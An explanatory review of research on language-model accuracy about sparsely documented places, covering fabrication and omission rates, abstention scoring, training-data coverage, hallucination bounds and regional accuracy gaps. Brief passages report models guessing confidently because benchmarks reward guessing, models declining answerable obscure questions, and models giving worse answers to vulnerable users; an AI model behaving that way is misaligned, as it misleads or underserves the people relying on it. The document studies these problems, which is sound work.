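# How accurate language models are about sparsely documented places

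## What does it mean for a model to be less accurate about some places?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large collection of text and uses them to answer questions. Many of those questions are about particular places: where to vote, which roads are open in winter, whether a clinic takes walk-in patients. About half of US adults used AI chatbots by February 2026. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) note in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* that searching for information was among the most common uses.

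The text that language models draw on covers some places much more than others. A big city appears across news sites, review platforms, government portals and encyclopedia articles, while a remote county may have little more than a short official website. A place's text footprint is the amount of online text and data that mentions the place and the facts about it. A sparsely documented place is one with a small text footprint, whatever its population or wealth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the science, lists weaker recall of facts about lower-income countries among the known limits of these systems. Whether a similar gap exists between a city and a remote county in the same country depends first on what counts as a wrong answer.

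Suppose a model is asked for the opening hours of the county health clinic in two counties, and it answers correctly for the one that contains a city of several million people. The other county is remote, and its only clinic opens on Tuesdays and Thursdays from nine to three. The model may give the right hours for this clinic too, or it may give wrong ones, such as Monday to Friday from eight to five, in the same confident tone. It may also say only that county clinics usually keep weekday office hours and that it is wise to call first, which is true but doesn't tell someone planning a forty-mile drive on a Wednesday that the clinic will be closed.

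The wrong hours may also be the real hours of another clinic, such as one in a county with the same name in another state. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) illustrates this kind of error with the question "When does the school year start?" A model tends to answer September, which is right for the United States but wrong for Australia, India and Japan. It probably learned the different dates during training but fails to select the one that fits the place. The paper's strictest score therefore gives credit only if the model answers the same question correctly for two countries. If each country were scored separately, a model that always answers September would still get full credit for the United States.

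When a question asks for a list, such as "Which clinics are there in this county?", the model can name a clinic that does not exist or leave out one that does. Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of error for restaurants. Their fabrication rate is the share of recommended restaurants that match no real local establishment, and their omission rate is the share of real restaurants that the model never mentions. One rate can be low while the other is high. If a model only ever names three of a county's ten clinics, its fabrication rate is zero and its omission rate is 70 per cent. Any list of ten restaurants from a district with three hundred leaves out most of them, so the omission rate counts only restaurants that never appear, no matter how often the researchers ask or for whom.

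Finally, the model may abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the answer is not known. Abstention matters because two models can be equally accurate while one gives far more wrong answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, two small, older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave a sound description of 38.80 per cent of the subjects. Gemma was wrong on 58.67 per cent and almost never abstained, while Llama was wrong on 30.00 per cent and abstained on about 31 per cent. Someone looking for a clinic would be safer with Llama. Too much abstention makes a model useless, though, and the paper recommends "constructive abstention", in which the response explains where to find reliable information. For someone looking for a clinic, the response could give the telephone number of the county health department.

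Ordinary accuracy gives no credit for abstaining, so it rewards guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) uses a score that adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts a point for an incorrect one and gives nothing for an abstention. A model that is right half the time and wrong the other half then scores zero, the same as one that never answers. The right size for the penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and one point is probably too little when the answer sends a patient to a clinic that is closed.

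### Where the answer comes from

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in its training text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings, called parameters, to make the word that came next a little more probable. This process does not build a directory of clinics. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, contrast a keyword search engine, which returns documents, with a language model, which generates its response from its parameters. Rare facts often leave a weaker trace in the parameters than facts the text repeats, so the model frequently answers questions about them with a fluent guess.

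A closed-book answer draws only on the model's parameters. Retrieval supplies the model with outside documents when it answers. Somebody may choose the documents in advance, as when a county loads its service directory into a chatbot, or the system may look for them itself on the web or in an encyclopedia, which is called live search. Accuracy on a closed-book test depends on what the model learned in training, while accuracy on a test with live search also depends on whether a suitable page exists, whether the system finds it and whether the model reads it correctly.

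Researchers compare a model's accuracy across places with a geographic knowledge probe, a set of questions with known answers about many places. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) contains 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Some come from official statistics ("What is the median household income in County X?") and others from local newspapers and local Reddit forums. The researchers mark the answers against reference data, called the ground truth. A numerical answer passes if it is within 2 per cent of the official figure. A second language model judges the other answers, and it agreed with human markers in 96 per cent of 200 sampled cases. The researchers also recorded how often each model gave a substantive answer, and they tested some models both closed-book and with web search.

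Probes can only test facts that somebody has documented, so they are weakest for sparsely documented places. Gao and colleagues drew their statistical questions from the 681 counties that had complete data on all 34 of their indicators, and they acknowledge that rural counties with little online presence remain underrepresented. The rural counties in such a test are likely to be the better-documented ones, so the measured gap may be too small. Poor reference data can also make the gap look too large, because a model that correctly names a real clinic missing from a directory appears to have made it up.

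Here a probe always means questions and answers. In this literature, "probing" can also mean examining a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers inside it that correspond to location or distance. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) separates that work from tests of whether a model can recall geographic facts. A model might represent a county's position quite well and still give the wrong clinic hours.

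### Facts, opinions and the person asking

Research on "geographic bias" often mixes factual accuracy with two other subjects. One is a model's opinions of places. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham sent ChatGPT 20.3 million queries that forced it to choose between two places, such as whether SoHo or the Upper West Side has better pizza. The questions range from highly subjective ones (where people are more beautiful) to ones with reasonably well-defined measures (which country has the fastest-growing technology sector), and most have no ground truth. A consistent preference for rich places can do harm, but it doesn't measure factual accuracy, since a model could have that preference and still get every clinic's hours right.

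Opinions about a place do affect models' answers to factual questions. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) describes how models associate place names with reputations, such as the Marais in Paris being a calm historic quarter, and how easily these are mistaken for facts about an exact location. If the question is how many shops are within a short walk of a given address, an answer based on the district's reputation is wrong and should be counted as an error.

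A separate question is how a model treats the person asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, varied the user's apparent English proficiency, education and country of origin, and found that accuracy and refusals changed with them. Chen and colleagues gave models the same list of real restaurants for every user profile, but the restaurants recommended to the richest profiles still had an average bill more than twice that of the restaurants recommended to the poorest. Studies of treatment change the user and keep the place the same, whereas a study of accuracy about places has to change the place and keep the user the same.

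In practice, the two effects can fall on the same people, since many of those who ask about a poor rural county live there. Language also makes errors harder to interpret, because a model that does badly on questions about Nigeria asked in Hausa may lack the facts or may have misread the questions. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tries to separate these causes and attributes most of the shortfall to missing knowledge, while an earlier study of 15 African languages attributed poor performance to language understanding. This disagreement is a reason to be careful with any comparison of places that also changes the language.

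### Rural, poor, minority-majority, sparsely documented

These four properties overlap much less than you might expect from how often they appear together in discussions of who gets worse answers. Only "rural" has a standard nine-step scale, the USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural-Urban Continuum Codes*, which date from 1974. The codes sort US metro counties by the size of their metro area, and all other counties by the size of their urban population and whether they border a metro area. The table shows the current thresholds, from the Southern Rural Development Center's *USDA ERS Releases Updated Rural-Urban Continuum Codes for U.S. Counties* (2024), beside the three groups that Gao and colleagues used in *LocalBench*.

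| Code | Type | Definition | Group in *LocalBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metro | Metro area of 1 million people or more | Urban |
| 2 | Metro | Metro area of 250,000 to 1 million | Urban |
| 3 | Metro | Metro area of fewer than 250,000 | Urban |
| 4 | Nonmetro | Urban population of 20,000 or more, adjacent to a metro area | Suburban |
| 5 | Nonmetro | Urban population of 20,000 or more, not adjacent | Suburban |
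| 6 | Nonmetro | Urban population of 5,000 to 20,000, adjacent | Suburban |
| 7 | Nonmetro | Urban population of 5,000 to 20,000, not adjacent | Rural |
| 8 | Nonmetro | Urban population of fewer than 5,000, adjacent | Rural |
| 9 | Nonmetro | Urban population of fewer than 5,000, not adjacent | Rural |

The "suburban" label for codes 4 to 6 is misleading, because the Department of Agriculture counts them as nonmetro, which is what most American research means by rural, and the suburbs of large cities are mostly in metro counties. County codes are also coarse. A nonmetro county can contain a town of up to 50,000 people, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural Classifications*, and the Center on Rural Innovation's *What is rural?* notes that finer codes for census tracts identify rural communities inside large metro counties. Comparisons over time also need care, because the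 2023 edition raised the minimum size of an urban area from 2,500 to 5,000 people.

Rural counties are poorer on average. Farrigan, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Rural America at a Glance*, put median household income in 2023 at $60,459 in nonmetro areas and $81,270 in metro areas. But adjusted for the cost of living, the nonmetro figure ranges from $55,179 in Louisiana to $88,513 in Connecticut, which is well above the national median. In an older count by the USDA Economic Research Service, 301 of 353 persistently poor counties were nonmetro, but these made up only 15.2 per cent of all nonmetro counties.

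Counting people rather than counties makes persistent poverty look less rural. Affordable Housing Online's *Research shows the poorest places in America are mostly rural* reports that only 1.7 million of the 4.6 million poor people in persistently poor counties live in rural areas, because a few dense counties such as the Bronx hold so many. About 85 per cent of the 309 counties in the U.S. Census Bureau's *309 Counties Had Sustained High Poverty for Two Decades* (2026) are in the South, so a comparison of poor and rich counties is partly a comparison of the South with the rest of the country.

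Race overlaps with rurality even less. Axios' *The majority-minority shift changing rural America* (2026) counts 403 counties where non-Hispanic white residents are less than half the population, 221 of them nonmetro and 182 metro. That is about 11 per cent of the country's 1,958 nonmetro counties and 15 per cent of its 1,186 metro counties. The rural population was 76 per cent non-Hispanic white in 2020, according to the Carsey School of Public Policy's *Growing Racial Diversity in Rural America*. A model could therefore be inaccurate about rural counties but accurate about most majority-minority places, or the other way round.

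Sparse documentation has no official code, so researchers approximate it, for instance by counting reviews or web pages. It tends to follow the other properties: *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) cites several studies that found much less user-generated content in lower-income and non-urban settings. But a thinly populated county with a famous national park may have a huge amount written about it, and Chen and colleagues suggest that some affluent, walkable neighbourhoods have niche restaurants that are well known to residents but rarely mentioned online. More text doesn't always help either. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) describes a "poverty of precision" in densely documented cities, where models struggle with the slang and tangled conversation of local social media.

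### When has a gap closed?

The accuracy gap between two groups of places is the difference in their shares of correct answers, in percentage points. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly for cities and 70 per cent for remote counties, and its successor reaches 98 and 94 per cent. The gap has fallen from 20 points to 4. The error rate has fallen from 10 to 2 per cent for cities and from 30 to 6 per cent for remote counties, so it is still three times as high for remote counties.

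Health researchers have argued over these two measures for decades. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, explain when they disagree. If both error rates fall, the gap in points shrinks whenever the worse-served group improves by more points, but the ratio shrinks only if that group's errors fall by a larger proportion. In the example, both groups' errors fell by 80 per cent, so the ratio did not change. The measures can also move in opposite directions. Between 1950 and 1988, the difference between Black and White infant mortality in the United States fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, while the Black rate went from 64 to 107 per cent above the White rate.

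*Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) gives a reason to distrust both the gap between two error rates and their ratio. Scanlan imagines a test that 20 per cent of an advantaged group and 37 per cent of a disadvantaged group fail. If the pass mark is lowered, the failure rates drop to 5 and 13 per cent. The gap narrows from 17 points to 8 while the ratio rises from 1.85 to 2.60, although neither group has changed. As failure becomes rarer, the people who still fail are the lowest scorers, among whom the disadvantaged group is overrepresented. A generally better model may have the same effect as a lower pass mark, because the questions it still gets wrong are the hardest ones, and more of those are about sparsely documented places.

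Scanlan instead estimates the distance between the two groups' underlying distributions, assuming that both follow a bell curve. For the cities and remote counties above, that distance falls from about 0.76 to 0.50 standard deviations. By this measure the places did become more alike, but the distance shrank by about a third, while the gap in points shrank by four fifths. The bell curve is a strong assumption for a set of quiz questions, so it seems safer to report each group's accuracy, from which readers can calculate the gap and the ratio, than to rely on any single figure.

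The gap in accuracy also depends on whether unanswered questions count. A model might answer all 100 questions about a city and get 90 right, but answer only 40 of 100 questions about a remote county and get 36 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered is 90 per cent for both places. Across all the questions, its accuracy is 90 per cent for the city and 36 per cent for the county, a gap of 54 points. The model gave fewer false answers about the county, four compared with ten, but left 60 questions about it unanswered.

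## Why would thin documentation of a place lead to wrong answers?

Before a model can give a clinic's hours from memory, somebody has to put them on a web page. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, has to find the page, and the developer's filters have to keep it. Training then has to store the hours strongly enough in the model's parameters, and the model has to produce them instead of a more common answer. When little has been written about a place, any of these steps can fail. Researchers have measured several of the steps separately, often with US data and models from 2022 or earlier. None of these studies traces a county's facts from the web page to the answer, so this account of the whole process is partly inference.

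### Who writes about a place

Volunteers write much of the freely available text and data about places, above all on Wikipedia and on OpenStreetMap, a map that anyone can edit. In *Not at Home on the Range*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2016) compared 218,709 English Wikipedia articles about places in the contiguous United States. They grouped the articles by county and ranked the counties on a six-step scale from core urban to entirely rural. They then traced each article's text to its editors, and counted an editor as locally focused on a county if at least 10 per cent of that person's edits to articles about places concerned it. Locally focused editors wrote 37.6 per cent of the text about core urban counties and 4 per cent of the text about entirely rural ones.

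In a sample of 25 articles about places in entirely rural counties, 61.3 per cent of the words added by locally focused editors gave rich local information, such as the history or culture of the area, compared with 24.0 per cent for other editors. Bots and batch-editing tools supply some of the text that local people don't. They supplied a median of 4.5 per cent of the text for core urban counties and 23.4 per cent for entirely rural ones, and over 60 per cent in many rural counties. A typical bot sentence gives the number of people, households and families at the 2010 census.

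In the United States, rural areas have more Wikipedia articles per resident than cities do, with one for every 467 residents of entirely rural counties and one for every 2,238 residents of core urban ones. The amount of text about a place is a poor guide to how much of it would help someone who lives there. A model might do well on a rural county's population, which a bot has copied into Wikipedia, and badly on its clinics. This is a prediction from Johnson and colleagues' data, as they did not test language models. They also looked at China as a case without bulk imports. The law there restricts the use of detailed geographic data, and OpenStreetMap had fewer roads and buildings per head in rural areas than in urban ones, the reverse of the American pattern.

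Volunteers do not necessarily fill the gaps as a project matures. Thebault-Spieker, Hecht and Terveen's *Geographic Biases are ‘Born, not Made’* followed 23,329 OpenStreetMap contributors through 28 million manual edits up to February 2014, and found that most kept editing the kinds of places they had started with. The most active 1 per cent made 68 per cent of the edits, and on average they put less than a fifth of their work into rural counties, both early and late. Contributors who concentrated on rural counties also left sooner, after an average of 1.65 quarters compared with 1.9 for the rest.

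Whether this amounts to neglect depends on whether edits are compared with population or with the number of counties. The rural counties in the study held nearly 15 per cent of the US population and received roughly that share of edits. But they made up 63 per cent of all counties, and each has roads and lakes to map however few people live there. High-poverty counties were under-edited by either measure. They received about 10 per cent of the edits but had 14 per cent of the population and made up 24 per cent of the counties. Some of the rural edits may also be of little use to residents, because several of the most prolific rural contributors concentrated on counties with national parks and forests. Both studies are old, and volunteers have had years to improve the coverage since.

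### What the crawl and the filters keep

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of about 250 billion web pages that is not a representative sample of the web. In *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus*, Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues (2024) sampled 119,700 documents from three releases between 2019 and 2024 and used a language model to search them for street addresses and map coordinates. They estimate that 18.7 per cent of documents contain at least one, which would mean some 46 billion pages across the archive. However, they counted placeholders such as "123 Main Street" and didn't check where the addresses were. It is unknown how many of those pages concern remote counties. The idea that the crawl contains less about these counties is an inference from the sources it copies.

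Raw web text is full of advertising, privacy notices and computer code, so developers filter it before training. They often use a classifier, a small program that learns to tell "good" reference texts from random web pages and then scores every page by its resemblance to the good ones. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the classifier used for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, from its published description. Its reference texts were Wikipedia, books and web pages that popular Reddit posts had linked to. In an open copy of the collection of Reddit-linked pages, 1 per cent of the sites supplied 75 per cent of the documents, and the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* were at the top of the list.

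The researchers ran the classifier on articles from US high school newspapers, which exist in rich and poor, urban and rural places. Their regression covered 968 schools and controlled for home values, adult education, school size and several other factors. A newspaper in an entirely rural county scored about 7 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, than one in an entirely urban county. The effect is modest, and all the factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between newspapers. But the disadvantages add up for a small school in a poor rural district. The lower scores don't seem to reflect less accurate reporting, since the classifier gave similar scores to news outlets with good and bad records for accuracy.

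This result concerns text written *by* people in rural areas, not text *about* those areas. A student's article about a presidential election scores well wherever the student lives. For local information, the type of page may matter more than where the author lives. Doubling the length of an opinion piece in the school newspapers raised its score by about 9 points. A clinic's web page may contain only an address, a telephone number and opening hours, so it would probably score badly, although the study did not test such pages.

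*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their owner, used that page to identify the owner's work and location, and ran the sites through ten filters that developers have used to select training data. One filter scores pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia. When it removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it removed 22 per cent of those from cleaning companies and similar services. Another filter, which applies simple rules about length, repetition and common words, removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals'. Such losses probably do more damage where few other copies of the information exist. If a filter drops a city clinic's website, the clinic's hours may survive in directories and reviews, but a remote clinic's website may have been the only source for its hours.

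The same study found regional differences, mostly in the software that checks whether a page is in English. One program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of the pages mixed languages, but the software also misclassified English text that contained foreign names. Pages from richer countries did not fare significantly better than those from poorer ones. Lucy and colleagues did not separate rural from urban areas, so the evidence of a disadvantage for rural areas within one country comes mainly from the school newspapers. They also tested each filter alone, whereas developers apply several in a row and rarely publish the details.

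### How often a fact has to appear

Even when a page is in the training data, the model may not recall what was on it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) searched models' public training data and counted the documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For example, a document was relevant to the question of which city the poet Dante was born in if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest model, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and over 55 per cent when there were around 10,000.

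Questions about rare facts were not harder in themselves. People who answered a similar set of questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents caused the correct answers. It fell little on questions with few documents, because the first model had already done badly on them.

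Accuracy depends on how many documents contain both the place and the fact. For facts with fewer than five such documents, the number of times the subject appeared on its own no longer predicted accuracy. A model's training data may therefore mention a county many times but never give its clinic's hours. The document counts contain errors. In a manual check of 300 documents, 33 per cent contained the answer and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. Most of the trivia questions concerned facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. The hours of a rural clinic probably appear in far fewer, so applying the result to them means extrapolating beyond most of the data.

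At about the same time, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, using a method that took less work. They generated questions from Wikidata, a free database of facts, and used each subject's popularity to estimate how often people discuss it on the web. This works even when a developer keeps the training data secret, as most now do. The measure is cruder for places, because a county's popularity is a poor guide to how well any particular fact about it is documented.

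Later work has mostly confirmed the link between frequency and recall. Kumar, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge*, built new sets of questions about rarely mentioned subjects, and models did poorly on these too. The review by Badhe and colleagues gives more reasons why a model may fail on a fact that was in its training data. Each mention of a fact adjusts the parameters slightly, and later adjustments for more common material can undo the effect. Models also process text in pieces, and an unusual name may be split into many pieces that carry little meaning on their own. The settings that control how a model picks its words often exclude the least probable ones, which can rule out a rare but correct answer.

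Model size also affects recall. Larger models in the BLOOM family did better, but Kandpal and colleagues calculated that a model would need more than a quintillion parameters to match people on rare facts. They got that figure by extending a straight line far beyond the largest model they tested and assuming that nothing else about training changes, so it is not a reliable forecast for current models.

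Switching to another developer's model may not help much with a poorly documented place. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections and found that the same facts tended to be common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) measured how well two model families, OPT and BLOOM, predicted English-language tweets sent from within 25 kilometres of one of 927 airports. Both families predicted tweets from the United States and Britain best and tweets from South and Southeast Asia worst. This is indirect evidence about the training data, and it concerns how people write rather than facts about where they live. The sample also leaves out most remote places, because they are too far from an airport.

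### Facts that appear only once

These experiments show that accuracy falls as facts become rarer, but not how much error is unavoidable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum error rate from statistics alone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

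Both papers deal with arbitrary facts, which no pattern can predict. Birthdays are the standard example, because knowing a million birthdays doesn't help you work out the next one. The minimum depends on the singleton rate, the share of statements in the training data whose fact appears only once. If the data contains ten statements about three birthdays, with one birthday appearing eight times and the other two once each, the singleton rate is 20 per cent.

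The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the model has never seen. Suppose you read statements drawn at random from a very large body of text. If 20 per cent of them gave a fact that you saw only once, then about 20 per cent of the next statements you read will give a fact that is new to you, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Facts that appear once are therefore a sign of many others that do not appear at all, so the minimum error rate would hold even for a model that perfectly memorised everything it read. Such a model can only guess at a birthday it has not seen, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

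In full, the theorem gives this lower limit on the error rate, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, roughly the mismatch between the model's confidence and how often the training text supports it. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly miscalibrated, so δ would be large and there would be no limit. Training to predict text tends to keep δ small, so the theorem applies mainly to base models, which have had only that first stage of training, and not directly to the chatbots developers make from them.

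Suppose that 5 per cent of the statements about one county in the training data give a fact that appears nowhere else, and that the share for a second, remote county is 40 per cent. These figures are invented, since neither paper measured a singleton rate for a county. Read loosely, the theorem implies that a base model will be wrong on at least about 5 per cent of such questions about the first county and 40 per cent about the second. If both error rates were exactly at their minimum, the accuracy gap would be 35 points. The theorem doesn't set a minimum for the gap, which would be smaller if the model also did badly on the first county for some other reason.

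The theorem concerns the whole distribution of questions that a model learns from, so applying it county by county is an extrapolation. This matters a great deal when N is small, because the formula's third term, which allows for chance in a limited sample, is then very large. The table gives the guaranteed minimum for both counties, assuming 364 possible wrong answers and perfect calibration.

| Training statements about the county | Allowance for chance | Minimum error, 5 per cent singletons | Minimum error, 40 per cent singletons |
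|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 points | None | None |
| 1 million | 12 points | None | 28 per cent |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 3 per cent | 38 per cent |

No training set is likely to contain a million such statements about a remote county, so the theorem alone proves nothing about the error rate there. The reasoning behind it still makes a higher rate plausible. A model can also be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident about remote counties and too cautious about cities.

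Many local facts are also not arbitrary. Most clinics open on weekdays, so a guess at a clinic's hours will be right more often than a guess at a birthday. For a question with only two possible answers, such as whether the clinic accepts walk-in patients, m is 1 and this version of the theorem gives no minimum. The theorem also assumes that people ask about facts as often as the training text mentions them, but many residents may ask about something the web mentions once or never. Kalai and Vempala point out that public meeting notes may contain facts that appear nowhere else, and in a small county those notes could be the only record of a road closure.

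### Shared names and outdated pages

Besides guessing when a fact is missing, a model can give a fact about another place with the same name. Many US states have a Washington County, and a page from one of them may never name the state, because local readers already know it. If one Washington County has far more text than the others, the model is likely to associate the name most strongly with that county's clinic, and may give that clinic's hours when asked about a less documented Washington County. Adding the state to the question should help, but only if the training text connected the less documented county's clinic with its state.

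Lucy and colleagues met the same ambiguity when they assigned websites to countries. Their software had to decide from the surrounding words whether "Alexandria" meant the city in Egypt or the one in Virginia, and it assigned the right country to 91 per cent of websites. But this tested the labelling software, not the answers a model gives after training on such pages. No one has yet measured how many closed-book errors come from shared names. Standardised text may add to the confusion. Johnson and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles about rural places link to a narrower range of other articles, partly because so many repeat the same kind of census information. This repetition leaves less to distinguish one county from another.

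Even when no other place shares the name, the model can still give a plausible wrong answer. Badhe and colleagues explain that the most probable continuation for a rare fact is often a generic one, such as weekday office hours for a clinic that opens only twice a week. The error is hard to spot because the generic answer is true of many other clinics.

Outdated facts also cause wrong answers. A model's training data ends at some date, and a closed-book answer cannot reflect anything that changed afterwards. Old pages also stay online, so if ten pages give a clinic's former hours and one gives the new ones, the frequency results suggest that the model is more likely to give the former hours. In a city, a change of hours may soon produce new listings and reviews, while the only page about a rural clinic may be several years old. But businesses in a small town may open, close and move less often,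 in which case an old page does less harm. None of the work on frequency separates these effects by type of place, so it isn't clear which is stronger.

### Rewards for guessing

After a model's initial training, developers train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. This stage, called post-training, could in principle teach the model to admit when it doesn't know a clinic's hours. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this, because scoring answers by ordinary accuracy rewards guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining to answer. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests will end up with one that guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

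Suppose the model's guess that the clinic opens on weekdays from eight to five has a 30 per cent chance of being right. Under ordinary marking, the guess earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating in the question how confident the model must be before it answers, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the same guess would lose six points on average and abstaining would score better. The one-point penalty in *AA-Omniscience* corresponds to a threshold of 50 per cent.

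Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not stop it from guessing. In May 2025, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 this instruction and asked it three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Post-training can also make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and less closely after it.

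The argument about rewards applies to places, although it is not specifically about them. If a model is unsure more often about a remote county than about a city, a habit of guessing will produce more false answers about the county. But Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that post-training can also make models hedge or decline to answer obscure questions, sometimes even when they could have answered them. A resident of the remote county who asks when a clinic is open may therefore get invented hours from one chatbot and advice to call the clinic from another, although neither model has learned the hours.

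## How large are the gaps between countries and between regions of one country?

Most tests find that models are less accurate about poorer or less prominent places, as we would expect if thin web coverage leads to wrong answers, but the size of the gap varies a lot. It is about 12 points between the best-known and least-known regions of France, and less than 2 points between three rich or prominent cities and three poorer ones. Some of the largest regional differences reported are based on two or three examples.

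### Between countries

WorldBench (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024), an early large test, compared what models recalled about each country with World Bank statistics. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2024) reports that models made more errors about lower-income countries. That result concerns models from 2024 or earlier and is now mostly of historical interest.

Bhagat and colleagues asked GPT-4 and four open models for travel recommendations and stories about some 4,000 places in 190 countries, and repeated this with three random samples of places. They did not measure whether the responses were accurate. GPT-4's travel recommendations for Sub-Saharan Africa were 43 per cent less distinctive than those for North America, judging by how rare their words were in responses about other places. Stories set in North America named about twice as many locations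 as those set in Sub-Saharan Africa. GPT-4 was also more likely to reply that it did not know a place, or that nobody travels there, when the place was in a poor country.

A distinctive itinerary can still include invented restaurants. The researchers tried to check whether the recommended sights were near the town, but found this too difficult because many places share a name and some, such as the Himalayas, cover a huge area. Their data does help separate the effects of wealth and documentation. In all five models, the distinctiveness of the recommendations correlated more strongly with how often a large public training collection mentions the country than with GDP per head. For GPT-4, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.39 respectively. The difference is small, and rich countries also get more mentions, but it fits the earlier evidence that models better recall facts that appear often.

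*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a newer test, does measure accuracy. It tested 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the films that won a certain award between 2017 and 2022. Models lose points for leaving out correct items and for adding wrong ones. Without documents or search, the best model that answered without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5 out of 100. Models from every family did best on questions about South America, North America and Europe, and worst on those about Africa and Asia.

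This order doesn't match wealth very well, since South America is at the top while Asia, which includes Japan, is near the bottom. The order may depend heavily on which countries the questions cover. The United States accounts for 78 per cent of them. Of the 285 questions about African countries, 240 are about Egypt or South Africa, and only three are about Nigeria, the continent's most populous country. Two thirds of the questions about South America are about Brazil. The result for Africa therefore mostly reflects two of its best-documented countries, and models might well do worse on the others.

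The largest regional differences come from a navigation test. In *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2025) removed sections of real GPS traces and asked models to reconstruct them. A score of 100 means the real and reconstructed routes stay within 10 metres of each other. GPT-4.1 scored 67.4 in North America, 65.2 in Europe, 35.7 in the Middle East and 33.1 in Africa. The researchers conclude that models are consistently worse in the Global South.

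The test set is too uneven to support conclusions about differences between regions. Of its 569 traces, only two are from Africa, three from South America and three from South Asia. On the South Asian traces, all hikes in Bhutan, GPT-4.1 scored 81.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 42.4. All 30 traces from the Middle East come from one part of Iran. Southeast Asia has 203 traces, nearly all from Kuala Lumpur, and GPT-4.1 did exactly as well there as in North America.

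The type of journey also differs between regions. Of the 53 North American traces, 40 are drives, while all 39 from Sydney are hikes, and models generally reconstruct drives better than hikes. The researchers also gave the models a description of the roads around each gap, so a low score may be due to complicated or badly mapped paths rather than the model's lack of information about the region.

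### Between cities

Comparing individual cities avoids some of the problems of continental averages. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used OpenStreetMap and a public database of businesses and other places to write 2,100 multiple-choice questions for each city they studied. One type of question asks which of two names is a real place in Beijing, with "none of the other options" as a third choice. Others ask which places are near each other, which roads cross, how long a road is or what kind of business a place is.

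The researchers began with Beijing, London and New York, and later added Cairo, Kabul and Sucre in Bolivia because there is less information about them online. The table averages the overall scores of the seven models for which they report results in all six cities.

| City | GDP per head | Average accuracy, per cent | Random guessing, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $119,932 | 46.2 | 34.4 |
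| Sucre | $4,014 (Bolivia) | 42.3 | 34.7 |
| Beijing | $30,177 | 42.1 | 35.5 |
| Kabul | $1,188 | 40.5 | 33.6 |
| Cairo | $8,847 | 40.3 | 36.9 |
| London | $79,069 | 39.6 | 36.9 |

Wang and colleagues read these results as evidence that models make more errors about underrepresented places. But the three better-known cities average only 1.6 points more than the three poorer ones (42.6 per cent against 41.0), and without New York the poorer cities are very slightly ahead. The gap between New York and London, two rich English-speaking cities, is four times as large as the gap between the two groups.

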